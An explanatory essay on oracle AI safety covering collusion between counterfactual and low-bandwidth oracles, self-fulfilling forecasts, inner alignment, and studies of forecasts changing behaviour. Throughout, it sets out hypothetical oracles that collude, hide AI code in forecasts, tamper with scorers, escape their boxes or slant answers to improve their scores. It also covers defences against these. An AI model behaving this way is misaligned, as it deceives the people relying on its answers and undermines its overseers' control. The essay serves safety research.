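Oracles that reason functionally could help each other without another AI rewarding them. In the earlier bank example, the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.6p if depositors read a forecast p, and 0.3 if they read nothing. Suppose two counterfactual oracles forecast the failure, and each answer is independently erased 1 time in 20.

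If each oracle gives its best forecast in light of the other's influence, both announce about 0.48, with an expected squared error of 0.249. If both announce 0, meaning that the bank is certain to survive, the error falls to 0.205. When an erasure hides A's forecast, depositors probably read B's reassuring one, which makes the bank's survival easier to predict. A's forecast has the same effect when B's is hidden. Two oracles that knew they reasoned alike would therefore have a reason to announce 0.

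Here, causal reasoning does prevent the trade. If B announces 0, A can reduce its error to 0.163 by announcing 0.205. B then has a reason to raise its own forecast, and the adjustments continue until both forecasts return to 0.48.

### Influence without a bargain

Two counterfactual oracles can undermine each other's baseline even if neither tries to help the other. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a case where OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but it still accounts for people reading the other's.

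Suppose the two oracles forecast the company's profit from the first section, which is 4.2 + 0.6p if investors read a forecast p and 6 if they read nothing. If erasures occur 1 time in 20 and oracle B announces b, oracle A's best answer is

a = 0.95(4.2 + 0.6b) + 0.05 × 6 = 4.29 + 0.57b.

If they start at the baseline of 6 and keep adjusting to each other, their forecasts rise to 7.71, 8.68 and 9.24 and settle at 9.98, much closer to the self-fulfilling answer of 10.5 than to the baseline. If erasures happened 1 time in 100, the forecasts would settle at 10.39.

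A participant in the 2019 discussion described how this could happen through ordinary training. In the example, several groups build oracles to predict the stock market, and each oracle learns only from episodes in which its own answer is hidden. Unless the groups coordinate their erasures, people still read the other oracles' answers in those episodes, so each oracle learns to predict a market that the others have influenced.

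For the company, this only makes the answers hard to interpret. If a question has several self-fulfilling answers and erasures are rare enough, the oracles might settle near any of the stable ones. Their forecasts could then help cause a bank run even if none of the oracles prefers that result.

#### Oracles that simulate each other

Another participant imagined a stranger outcome, in which one oracle predicts share prices, another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world where it stays silent:

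1. In the first oracle's simulation, the crop forecast contains a coded program for a misaligned AI. Someone runs the program, and the AI manipulates the stock market until the share prices spell out its own code.
2. The first oracle reports these prices, so its forecast contains the program.
3. In the second oracle's simulation, people run the program from the share-price forecast, and the AI manipulates harvests until the crop yields spell out the same code.
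4. The second oracle reports these yields, which produces the crop forecast that the first oracle simulated.

Each forecast correctly describes what would happen if the oracle that made it stayed silent. Neither oracle is seeking a reward, so making them causal or episodic would not help.

The participant wasn't sure that this combination was dangerous. The argument shows that such a pair of forecasts could be consistent, but not that the oracles would find it. If both started from ordinary forecasts and adjusted to each other, they would probably reach another pair of ordinary forecasts. They would need some reason to arrive at the very few numbers that encode a working AI.

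The safety bound that Bengio and colleagues proved does not cover interactions of this kind.

### Low-bandwidth oracles answering in sequence

Low-bandwidth oracles are more exposed to collusion because they earn rewards for answers that people read, so Armstrong and O'Rourke advised users to reward each answer before asking for the next.

Armstrong later pointed out that causal oracles will collude if they answer in sequence and each can see the earlier answers. Suppose N answers together form a message that would lead people to build an AI that gives every oracle the maximum reward. The last oracle will complete the message if the others have supplied their parts. The oracle before it predicts this, so it supplies its part too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first oracle.

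The length of the message limits this kind of collusion. An answer chosen from a list of 32 can represent about one letter of text, so a message of 1,000 letters would require 1,000 oracles. All of them would have to be waiting for their rewards when the AI arose.

Counterfactual oracles don't collude in this way, because they earn nothing when people read their answers. They need the two-way exchange described above.

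Armstrong considers low-bandwidth oracles safe if they use causal decision theory and answer simultaneously, without seeing each other's answers. Their safety, like that of the counterfactual oracles, depends on what they expect from one another. He thinks functional oracles would still be dangerous in this arrangement.

Even a single low-bandwidth oracle could help a future AI. cousin_it gave the example of an oracle that recommends one course of action from a list. If one option would stop a misaligned AI that would otherwise give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different one.

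### Which assumptions are ordinary

All these counterexamples are thought experiments, but some of them assume much more than others.

| Counterexample | Speculative assumptions | Ordinary assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Message chain | A misaligned AI takes control before the forecast falls due and rewards the oracle for help in a world that did not occur; readers build what the answer describes | Prediction periods overlap |
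| Two-oracle trade | Each oracle can design an AI that readers will build, and expects its partner to do the same | Erasures are independent |
| Matching bank forecasts | The oracles reason functionally and can predict each other | Depositors react to forecasts |
| Mutual simulation | The oracles settle on forecasts that encode an AI | Each oracle considers the other's forecast |
| Mutual learning | None | Several oracles forecast the same thing, readers react, and erasures are independent |
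| Low-bandwidth sequence | The combined answers lead to an AI that rewards every oracle | Users ask for another answer before rewarding the last |

Mutual learning is the most immediate concern. It could affect simple forecasting programs that cannot plan or recognise one another. In the company example, it moves answers most of the way from the baseline to a self-fulfilling answer.

The message chain and the two-oracle trade both require an oracle that can fit a working AI design into its answer and get readers to build it. Hiding the design in the last digits of a forecast keeps the forecast accurate, but readers will not build the AI unless they decode those digits. The oracle therefore has to make the design easy enough to find and use, but not so obvious that readers recognise the danger.

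These objections still matter because Armstrong and O'Rourke intended their designs to work even for an oracle clever enough to find an answer that leads to its release. Such an oracle might also find an answer that leads people to build another AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke said their conclusion depends on taking precautions with multiple oracles, but their precaution for counterfactual oracles was to avoid asking a second one the same question after an erasure. This does not prevent the message chain or the trade when the oracles are answering different questions.

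### Erasing all the answers together

Armstrong's most direct fix extends the joint erasures from the previous section to every oracle that publishes during the scored oracle's prediction period. If nobody can read B's answer when an erasure hides A's, the term (1 − e)g disappears from the condition for the trade, and A can only lose h by giving a dangerous answer. Joint erasure also ties oracles that learn from each other to the true baseline, and it breaks the message chain. However, a misaligned AI that arises without help can still reward oracles whose prediction periods include its arrival.

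A company whose rivals refused to coordinate real erasures could use Holtman's design and hide their answers in the oracle's planning world instead.

But someone has to decide which systems count as oracles. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that many existing programs make predictions, some of which may be self-fulfilling, and that people can create asset bubbles without machines. A broad definition would remove much of the ordinary economy from the imagined world, while a narrow one would leave some sources of influence in place.

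The post suggests replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a simpler one that always gives a fixed forecast. If the simple oracle always forecast a profit of 6, the real one would predict 7.8, the profit after investors read that forecast. Users would learn about a world closer to their own, but they would have to replace other oracles too and make sure the real oracle had no influence over the choice of its replacement.

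### Breaking the chain

cousin_it agreed that users could break the chain by not using any oracle for N days after an erasure hides a forecast for N days ahead. No later oracle could then pass a message back to the one whose answer was erased. The cost depends mainly on the length of the forecasts. If people asked one question a day with erasures 1 time in 100, one-day forecasts would keep the oracles switched off about 1% of the time, but 30-day forecasts would do so about 23% of the time. A rival who kept using an oracle during the pause could restore the chain.

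Armstrong also suggested limiting oracles to predictions a few minutes ahead, so that another AI would have only minutes to take control and reward the oracle. He thought users might safely allow longer answers for shorter prediction periods. But the time limit would rule out forecasts of next year's profit and most of the contest's best questions, which asked about months or years of human work.

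Another option is for everyone to leave a gap in time by agreeing that no prediction period will include a certain date. No message could then pass back across that date. Oracles that finished before it would be safe from the chain, provided that no misaligned AI arose before then without their help. One gap would be enough, but cousin_it noted that people would be tempted to break such agreements to gain an advantage.

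### Making the reward hard to offer

Armstrong's next proposal makes the oracle reluctant to risk a shutdown. After an erasure, the oracle earns rewards throughout the year for a series of forecasts, but it values later rewards much less than earlier ones. If an AI takeover seems imminent, its makers shut it down, which cancels the whole year's rewards.

Suppose the oracle discounts rewards by 10% a day and receives 0.8 a day for honest forecasts. An AI that took over after 60 days and gave the maximum reward of 1 a day would increase the total value of the rewards by less than 0.05%. The oracle would therefore refuse the deal if it added more than about a 1-in-2,200 chance of shutdown. This protection depends on the limit of 1 a day, because an AI that could give enormous rewards might make up for the discount.

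The shutdown system must also work faster than the AI can seize it. Armstrong thought such a system might be easier to defend against an outside AI than against the AI it is meant to control. He also noted that the chain would disappear if every AI that might arise considered only the future effects of its actions. Developers may be able to design their own systems this way, but they have already failed to control the goals of a misaligned AI.

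Other participants proposed checking the predictions before anyone read them. One suggested installing real detectors for signs of an AI takeover. The oracle's simulation would include copies of the detectors, and if any copy went off, the oracle would display an error message instead of an answer. In the participant's example, the detectors look for molecular nanotechnology, so they would also go off if people developed it themselves, and they would miss an AI that took over by other means.

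Another participant suggested using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect a published result. The oracle would predict many possible messages from the future, and users would see only a statistical summary. Suppose 10 messages out of 100 came from a misaligned AI, and each message could change the probability of any result by at most 1%. Together, the ten could change it by at most about 10%. But the summary would also reveal very little about any one useful message.

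### A decision theory that refuses trades

Armstrong's last repair changes how the oracle reasons about others. He calls it "anti-FDT", after the initials of functional decision theory. An oracle that uses it makes its decision in two stages:

1. It assumes that its own decision procedure will produce a fixed default answer. It then works out what everyone else would do, including any copies of itself and any systems that predict it.
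2. It holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and chooses the answer with the best causal consequences for itself.

Suppose A uses this method with an honest default. In the first stage, it assumes that B expects an honest answer. B then has no reason to give a dangerous one, so A predicts that B will be honest. In the second stage, A's best response to an honest partner is to be honest too. This works even if B uses functional decision theory. Armstrong expects a group of oracles to be safe if all but one of them use the hybrid.

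A hybrid oracle's default has to be safe. In the two-oracle trade, an oracle with a dangerous default would expect a dangerous partner and respond with a dangerous answer.

B could also pretend that it would give the dangerous answer whatever A did. If A believed this, A would give the dangerous answer too. A must therefore recognise that B would gain nothing from the dangerous answer if A gave its default. A must also consider whether an earlier system built B to behave this way and, if so, reason about that system's incentives instead.

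Even when the hybrid works, it can lead an oracle to mispredict its partner. In the earlier example of two profit forecasters, if A's default is 6, A assumes that B will respond with 7.71 and so announces 8.68. But if B understands A's reasoning, B will announce 9.24, and A's best forecast would have been 9.56. A has avoided bargaining with B, but its answer describes neither the baseline nor the outcome it should have expected.

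Armstrong also warns against using the hybrid in an AI that acts for people. Such an AI defects against its own copy in the twins' dilemma, whatever its default, and so loses the benefits of cooperation. It would also try to build a successor that reasoned differently, so its makers would have to make sure that training didn't remove the hybrid.

The oracle also has to know which copy of itself it is. If it can't tell, even a causal oracle may choose the answer that would be best for all the copies to give. Armstrong suggested telling the oracle to behave as the one in a particular box, answering a particular question at a particular time. A commenter replied that if the oracle was an ordinary trained network, a distant superintelligence could simulate it and give the simulation the same instructions. Someone suggested making the oracle treat such simulations as impossible from the start,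 but the commenter objected that developers can't do this just by adding a sentence to the question.

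## Whether training produces an oracle that ignores its readers

The safety proof for the counterfactual oracle applies to a system that tries to maximise the reward its makers specified. But developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until its answers score well, not by installing a goal in it. Many different internal procedures can produce the same answers, so an oracle could score well throughout training while pursuing something other than its score on the present question.

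A system trained on one objective may end up pursuing another. Researchers call the task of making the two match the inner alignment problem. Wei Dai lists it in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* among the problems that erasures leave unsolved. He wants a system that minimises its loss on the current episode alone, on the assumption that an erasure has selected that episode for training.

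### Objections to learning from erased answers

In a 2019 online discussion of Armstrong's design, critics raised several doubts about whether a real learning system could become the oracle in the proof.

One critic worried about the reward of 0 that the oracle receives whenever people read its answer. A learning system would see many answers followed by zeros and might learn the wrong lesson from them. With a squared-error penalty, for example, 0 is the best possible score. Suppose the oracle forecasts a profit of 9 when the baseline is 6. It would score -9 if the forecast were erased, but it gets a perfect 0 each time people read it. If erasures happen 1 time in 20, an answer tried 13 times has about an even chance of never being erased, and so of looking flawless.

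Another participant asked why the developers couldn't skip the learning step after an episode in which someone read the answer. The critic agreed that this would solve the problem. Armstrong's experiment with 26 companies had already worked this way, and his version without a reward avoids the zeros.

The critic worried mainly about the early phase of training, when the oracle has had little feedback and tries answers more or less at random. It might stumble on a message that persuades readers to release it. The reply was that nothing in training pushes the oracle towards such a message, and that chance alone would almost never produce one. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of the 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 letters and spaces could persuade a reader to release the oracle, the probability that a random string is one of them would be 10⁻⁴³.

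That reply works for random text but not for short answers. About once in 101 tries, an oracle that picked whole percentages at random would say that a bank was certain to fail. The reply also works less well for a network that has learned to write from human text, which produces persuasive sentences far more often than chance would. Developers can reduce both risks by training the oracle on past questions before anyone reads its answers. The critic objected that this made the design ordinary training followed by use. The other participant answered that one element was still new, because nobody sees an answer the oracle will learn from until the episode is over.

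A third doubt concerned later copies of the oracle. Armstrong's oracle shuts down after each question, but a capable one would realise that an almost identical system will soon face a similar question. If it wants that system to succeed too, it still has a reason to escape. Others replied that this follows only if the oracle cares about its successors, and that its makers can choose an episodic objective, limited to the present question. The critic accepted this but pointed out that shutting the oracle down does not make it indifferent to what happens afterwards, so training has to do that.

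#### Whether the scorer can resist attack

The last objection was that the design only moves the problem. A machine scores the answers because people are too easy to manipulate, but then the machine must withstand a superintelligence. Nobody can check the machine by reading the answers, because the design forbids reading them.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed Dai's first view, that a scorer would be secure if it only measured the distance between an answer and its label. The scorer is still a physical device, he replied, and the oracle's output could affect it. Christiano thought gradient descent would not train an oracle to attack the scorer, and that the question belonged under inner alignment. Dai then worked through the kinds of system that training might produce:

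- One tries to minimise the number that the scorer records. It would tamper with the scorer if it could.
- Another tries to minimise the real distance between its answer and the label. It would leave the scorer alone, but it might change the label. If the label is a company's profit, it would have reason to get out of its box and alter the profit.
- The system he wanted minimises the real distance while treating the label as something it cannot influence, even if it can.

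All of them behave identically as long as training gives them no opportunity to tamper. Dai concluded that the problem was harder than he had thought, because training would have to converge on "a rather unnatural kind of agent." The simple scorer is still worth having because it leaves far fewer openings than a human judge, but its simplicity does not determine what the oracle is trying to do.

### Several oracles that fit the same data

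Rubi and Johannes generalise this point in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They identify several differences between oracles that historical data cannot reveal, besides whether an oracle is consequence-blind or consequence-aware.

| What the data leaves open | Safer oracle | Riskier oracle | When they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which world it predicts | One without its influence | The real one, including its readers' reactions | The answer changes the outcome |
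| Whether it weighs the effects of its answer | Consequence-blind | Consequence-aware | Different answers would have different effects |
| Whose accuracy it cares about | Only the present answer's | That of many answers | An answer affects later questions |
| Which connections it considers | Only what its answer causes | Also what its answer implies about similar systems | Copies of it answer related questions |

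The first two rows are easy to confuse. A person who says whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight is describing a fictional world, but she may still pick the answer that impresses her friends. Similarly, an oracle might describe a world where nobody reads its answer, but word the description to influence the people who do read it. Rubi and Johannes argue that predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it also makes the oracle blind to consequences.

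An oracle whose objective covers many answers might maximise its total accuracy, in which case it benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions. It might instead minimise its total error, and then it benefits from being asked fewer questions. If the expected penalty is 0.21 per question, an answer that discouraged the manager from asking ten more would reduce the oracle's expected total penalty by 2.1 points. Neither preference would show in historical data, where the answers have no effect on what anyone asks next.

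An oracle might also judge a forecast after the outcome is known, instead of when it answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will survive, and a regulator later asks it for advice about the same bank. If the oracle cared about the forecast's eventual score, it would have a reason to slant the advice.

Rubi and Johannes show how two oracles can give different answers even if neither has goals beyond the present question. One reports the probability it believes, and the other reports whatever will earn the best expected score. On historical questions a proper scoring rule makes these the same, so if both believe an event had a 70% chance, both announce 70%. Suppose instead that people read the answers, and that event A will have an 80% chance if the oracle announces 80% and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. The expected squared error is 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.21 for the second,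 so the oracle that maximises its score announces 80%. Both forecasts would be truthful, so the other oracle could give either one, depending on something else about how it works. If A is the failure of a bank, the score-maximising oracle has made failure the likely result, although nothing in its training record distinguished it from the truthful one.

There is some reason to expect training to produce a truthful oracle. Both a truthful oracle and one that maximises its score have to estimate the probabilities, but the second must also calculate what to announce, which doesn't improve its score on historical data. If training favours simpler procedures, it should therefore favour honest reporting. This argument is plausible, but nobody has shown how strong the tendency is in a large network. The argument would also weaken if developers later rewarded the oracle for its results in use, because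 the extra calculations would then raise its score.

Rubi and Johannes are also tentative about the other differences. They think an oracle that optimizes for one question at a time is a plausible default, and they hope that causal reasoning is too. They think an oracle that ignores all the consequences of its answers is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

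### Learning rules that reach past the episode

The training method affects how likely each kind of oracle is. In the discussion of Dai's post, Ofer described a simple method that examines only the current episode. The developers replace all the network's parameters with random ones if it fails and leave it unchanged if it succeeds.

Suppose an honest network succeeds 80% of the time, so it lasts five episodes on average. Another kind answers in ways that make later questions easier and succeeds 99% of the time, so it lasts 100. If one random network in 20 is of the second kind, that kind will be in use slightly more than half the time. Networks that make their later questions easier last longer, even though the method never compares one episode with another.

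Ofer later withdrew the suggestion that common training methods work like this, though he thought evolutionary methods might. Dai explained that gradient descent differs from evolutionary methods because it calculates how to reduce the loss on the current episode. It therefore moves the network away from any setting that makes the current answer worse to improve later ones. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward within each episode.

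Evan Hubinger, who took part in the contest as evhub, distinguished two ways an oracle could come to care about later episodes. The training method might select for it, as Ofer's does. Or the method might not select for it, but networks that care about the future might be simpler or easier to find. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns to value rewards several steps ahead within an episode, and the developers mark where the episode ends. That boundary is less clear outside training, and Hubinger expected the system to keep planning past it. Dai replied that this is less likely for the design under discussion, because an oracle trained on labelled answers has no steps to plan across. He also thought there were too many such possible failures to block one at a time.

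#### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the first of these possibilities in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a change hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. They built small tasks in which a system could improve its results either by doing the intended work or by changing its future inputs.

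In the first task, a system predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the honest prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no noise on the next turn. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to 1.25. If the first number's variance is more than 0.25, the system more than makes up for this loss on the next turn.

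In the second task, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last turn | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last turn | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the present turn and lowers the reward on the next by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only the present reward, so it should always defect.

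Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%, without changing the loss or the reward. In large populations the learners often failed, giving false predictions in the first task and cooperating in the second. The selection step compares learners on their latest results, and those that do best are often the ones that accepted worse results earlier.

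One result is harder to explain by selection. Krueger and colleagues also trained a single agent, with no population, by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each move. They gave future rewards no weight, but this did not guarantee that the agent would maximize its immediate reward. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly observes what happens when it defects after defecting, which earns −½, and when it cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperation then looks at least as good as defection, although switching to defection would earn a higher reward on any single turn.

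Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner. This reduced failures in both tasks to near the level of ordinary training, but with ten learners and selection after every turn, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in a third experiment, a simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people use the service less if the top article does not interest them. They ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 learners and selecting among them every 10 steps. Selection made the recommendations accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed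 faster. Selection increased these changes only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced them among weaker learners.

These were tiny systems in environments built to allow the effect, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a large model would fail. But they show that adding a seemingly harmless selection step can make an unmanipulative learner manipulative. Erasures alone would not prevent this. If a firm ran ten counterfactual oracles for a year and kept the one with the best scores on erased answers, no erased answer would have influenced its own outcome. But the oracle's other answers may have led people to ask easier questions, and the firm would be selecting for that. Context swapping would help only if each oracle served a separate group of users. It would not help if all ten forecast the same stock market, because they would share one environment.

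### Learning from outcomes that forecasts changed

Research on predictions that change outcomes has since grown into a field called performative prediction, much of which has a different aim from Armstrong's. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers look for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about, and some of these algorithms try to anticipate how the data will change. This is sensible for a traffic app. But a model that anticipates its own influence and looks for the best result is consequence-aware, so a developer who borrowed the field's most successful methods could end up with the kind of oracle Armstrong wanted to avoid.

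Other recent work examines the simpler practice of retraining a model on whatever happened after its last predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which proposes tests for whether predictions affect outcomes, cites earlier findings that a model raises more false alarms if people rely on it too heavily and it is later retrained on cases it had already judged. This might happen in a hospital if doctors recorded a disease because the model had predicted it, and the next version of the model learned from those records.

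A predictor that ignores its own influence can also confirm false theories. Suppose an oracle forecasts the success of many start-ups like Heitzig's, where a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 becomes accurate once announced. By chance, the first few founders to ask in the morning do well. The oracle starts to announce 0.9 in the morning and 0.1 in the afternoon, and both forecasts prove accurate. Further training reinforces the false theory that the time of day itself affects success. Readers would be better off if the oracle modeled its influence on them, even though it isn't trying to influence anyone.

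In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model generalises when both the people it learned from and the people it will serve react to its predictions. In their worst case, the first group fulfils the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model's record is misleadingly good. They prove limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with real data on job training that officials assigned with the help of predictions. They find that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it, although retraining on the altered data can sometimes tighten these limits. Armstrong's erasures involve a similar trade-off, since each one provides an undistorted observation but nobody can use the erased answer.

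### Whether careful credit assignment is enough

Training strengthens whatever in the network led to a good score, a process called credit assignment. In a later online exchange, one commenter argued that careful credit assignment solves the problem. Developers reward self-fulfilling prophecies if they read a forecast, act on it and then train on the outcome. They can avoid this by not looking at any forecast they will train on until its outcome is known.

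Evidence from small networks supports this. Krueger and colleagues' learners behaved as intended under ordinary gradient training, and Hudson's manipulative networks began to unlearn manipulation once the gradient no longer passed through the user's choice.

A second commenter replied that a superintelligent oracle could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling prophecies exist, even if it had never met one in training. In this commenter's example, people ask an oracle to complete a text, X. The oracle considers the possibility that a misaligned AI has taken over and studied the oracle's parameters. That AI could have filled the solar system with copies of X, each followed by words that would turn the oracle into a misaligned AI if the oracle produced them. Most copies of X would then be followed by those words, so the oracle predicts them, and the prediction comes true. The first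 commenter found this far-fetched and said he would gladly have this worry in place of the more serious ones about AI agents.

The example depends on whether the oracle counts copies of a document. If it predicts how most copies of X continue, a single future flooded with copies could outweigh all the others. If the question is about one dated document, the number of copies is irrelevant, and a takeover with a probability of 1% should get about 1% of the weight. Users can therefore avoid much of this danger by asking precise questions. The remaining danger is similar to that of the message from a future AI, discussed in the previous section.

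The general reply is harder to dismiss, but it shows less than it seems to. Any good forecaster of banks must know that gloomy forecasts can cause runs, and Bengio's Predictor is designed to learn this. But an oracle that understands self-fulfilling answers also needs a reason to choose them. Careful credit assignment ensures that training supplies no such reason, but the network could still have one, because the oracles that Rubi and Johannes describe would all receive the same credit. The 2026 safety bound leaves the same gap, because it depends on how common dangerous predictors are among those with a low loss.

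One participant in the 2019 discussion suggested assigning credit more narrowly. Developers would collect cases in which both the answers and the decisions about whether to read them were random. They would then train the oracle only on the direct effect of its answer on the score, holding the rest of the world as it would be after a blank answer. The critic doubted that this would keep working under continual retraining. It would also still be a rule for assigning credit, so it would have the same limit.

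### What a draw after the answer guarantees

Armstrong's design adds something that careful credit assignment on old data lacks. Because the random draw comes after the answer, the oracle cannot tell training from use, which is the guarantee Christiano describes in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If B is some kind of bad answer and E is an erasure, then

P(B | E) = P(B | no E).

Developers can use the erased answers to estimate how often the oracle goes wrong. If 300 erased answers contain no error of a certain kind, developers can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 1%, provided that the oracle has not changed in the meantime. If 1 answer in 20 is erased, collecting 300 would take about 6,000 questions.

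Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to keep the draw unpredictable, and he is probably right about today's forecasting programs. A secure generator would still be an easy precaution against an oracle that might infer the next number from a flawed one.

Erasures also resolve an ambiguity that historical data cannot. An oracle that predicted the real world, including its readers, would forecast a profit of 10.5 for the company in the first section. After an erasure, the profit would be 6 and the squared error about 20, so training would push the oracle's forecasts towards the baseline.

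The guarantee covers only accuracy, because that is what the scorer measures. Training would do much less to correct an oracle that lost very little accuracy by influencing its readers. For example, changing the third decimal place of a probability adds at most 0.00008 to the expected squared error, so an oracle that used that digit to influence its readers would get almost no correction.

An oracle with a low rate of bad answers may still occasionally give a dangerous one that the scorer would penalise heavily. If 1 answer in 20 is erased, people would read an average of 19 such answers before one was erased and training could correct the oracle. If a single reading is enough to release the oracle, the correction comes too late. To find such an oracle beforehand, developers would need a way to examine how the network arrives at its answers, which Dai suggested for inner alignment in general.

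## How far answers move people in practice

How much harm a manipulative oracle could do depends partly on how strongly people react to its answers. Honest answers influence people too, so manipulation also requires selection for influence, meaning a process that favours an answer because of how people will react to it. Most studies with human participants measure either people's reactions or this selection, but not both. Evidence that forecasts change behaviour therefore doesn't show that a forecaster chose them for that purpose.

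### Forecasts and the events they describe

News outlets increasingly report a candidate's probability of winning an election instead of an expected share of the vote. Both figures can come from the same polls, but they give readers different impressions. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 members of a survey panel a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. On average, people who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%, while people who read the equivalent probability, an 87% chance of winning, expected her to get 64.6% of the vote.

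The researchers then tested whether such forecasts affect voting in a five-round game with 1,171 players. Each player started with $15, was randomly assigned to one of two teams, saw a randomly chosen forecast of the team's chances, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 otherwise. When the forecast probability was 20 points away from even odds, the voting rate fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points away, it fell by 6.9. Changing the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

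Lower turnout does not necessarily change the winner. Suppose 51% of potential voters support candidate A, and 60% of each side would normally vote. If a confident forecast that A will win reduces turnout by 3.4 points on both sides, A still wins with 51%. If it reduces turnout only among A's supporters, A's share falls to 49.5% and the forecast turns out wrong. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that forecasts affected one side more than the other. They suspect that the 2016 presidential election was different, because forecasts of a Clinton victory appeared mostly in outlets with liberal audiences. They did not measure the effect on that election, and a $1 game is only a rough model of an election.

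Earlier studies provide some evidence about real voters. Voting after the release of exit polls lowered turnout in French overseas territories by 12 percentage points. In American field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close increased turnout among those the callers reached, but postcards with a similar message had no detectable effect.

Forecasts can also influence other forecasts. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This was a single episode, but it shows how people might treat an oracle's mistake as evidence in their own predictions.

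#### When a harmful forecast looks accurate

Medical forecasts can have a more direct effect, because hospitals often use them to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts reserving the therapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

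The measure of accuracy in this example is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Suppose equal numbers of patients have slow and fast tumours and, when everyone gets treatment, 60% of the slow-tumour group and 40% of the fast-tumour group survive for six months. The AUC is then 0.60. If withdrawing treatment from the fast-tumour group halves its survival to 20%, the AUC rises to 0.71, so the hospital would see a more accurate model even though more patients were dying.

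The reverse can happen when a hospital gives extra treatment to high-risk patients. If the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls, so the hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, if a model's probabilities match observed frequencies both before and after deployment, the model is useless for treatment decisions because using it has changed no outcomes.

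Their proof covers a simple case with one treatment and two kinds of patient, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They add numerical simulations but no measurements of patients. The work therefore shows that forecasts can be accurate after deployment and still harm patients, but not how often this happens. Doctors do sometimes use forecasts to decide how to treat patients. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to help them avoid aggressive treatment for patients who are unlikely to benefit.

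#### A forecast with little measured effect

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates the chance that each middle-school student will graduate from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The forecasts sorted students well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk.

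To measure the effect of a label, the researchers compared students just above and below the cut-off between risk categories, who were almost alike except for their labels. A higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the label may have had no effect. An earlier randomised trial of a similar system, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

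One possible reason is that the forecasts did not trigger any particular action. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set instructions for responding to the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. By contrast, when a hospital withholds treatment from patients who score below a cutoff, the forecast directly affects what happens to them.

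Even a small effect could give an oracle a reason to distort its forecasts. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of graduating, a high-risk label would raise it to 85%, and schools apply the label to any forecast of 78% or less. If the oracle is scored by squared error against the outcome, honestly announcing 80% gives an expected error of 0.160. Announcing 78% gets the student labeled and lowers the expected error to about 0.132. The oracle would therefore overstate the risk, and the student would benefit. If the label had no effect, announcing 80% would give the lower expected error. The oracle in this example is hypothetical and is not the Wisconsin system.

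### How far AI-written text changes minds

An oracle that can write at length can also influence readers by argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

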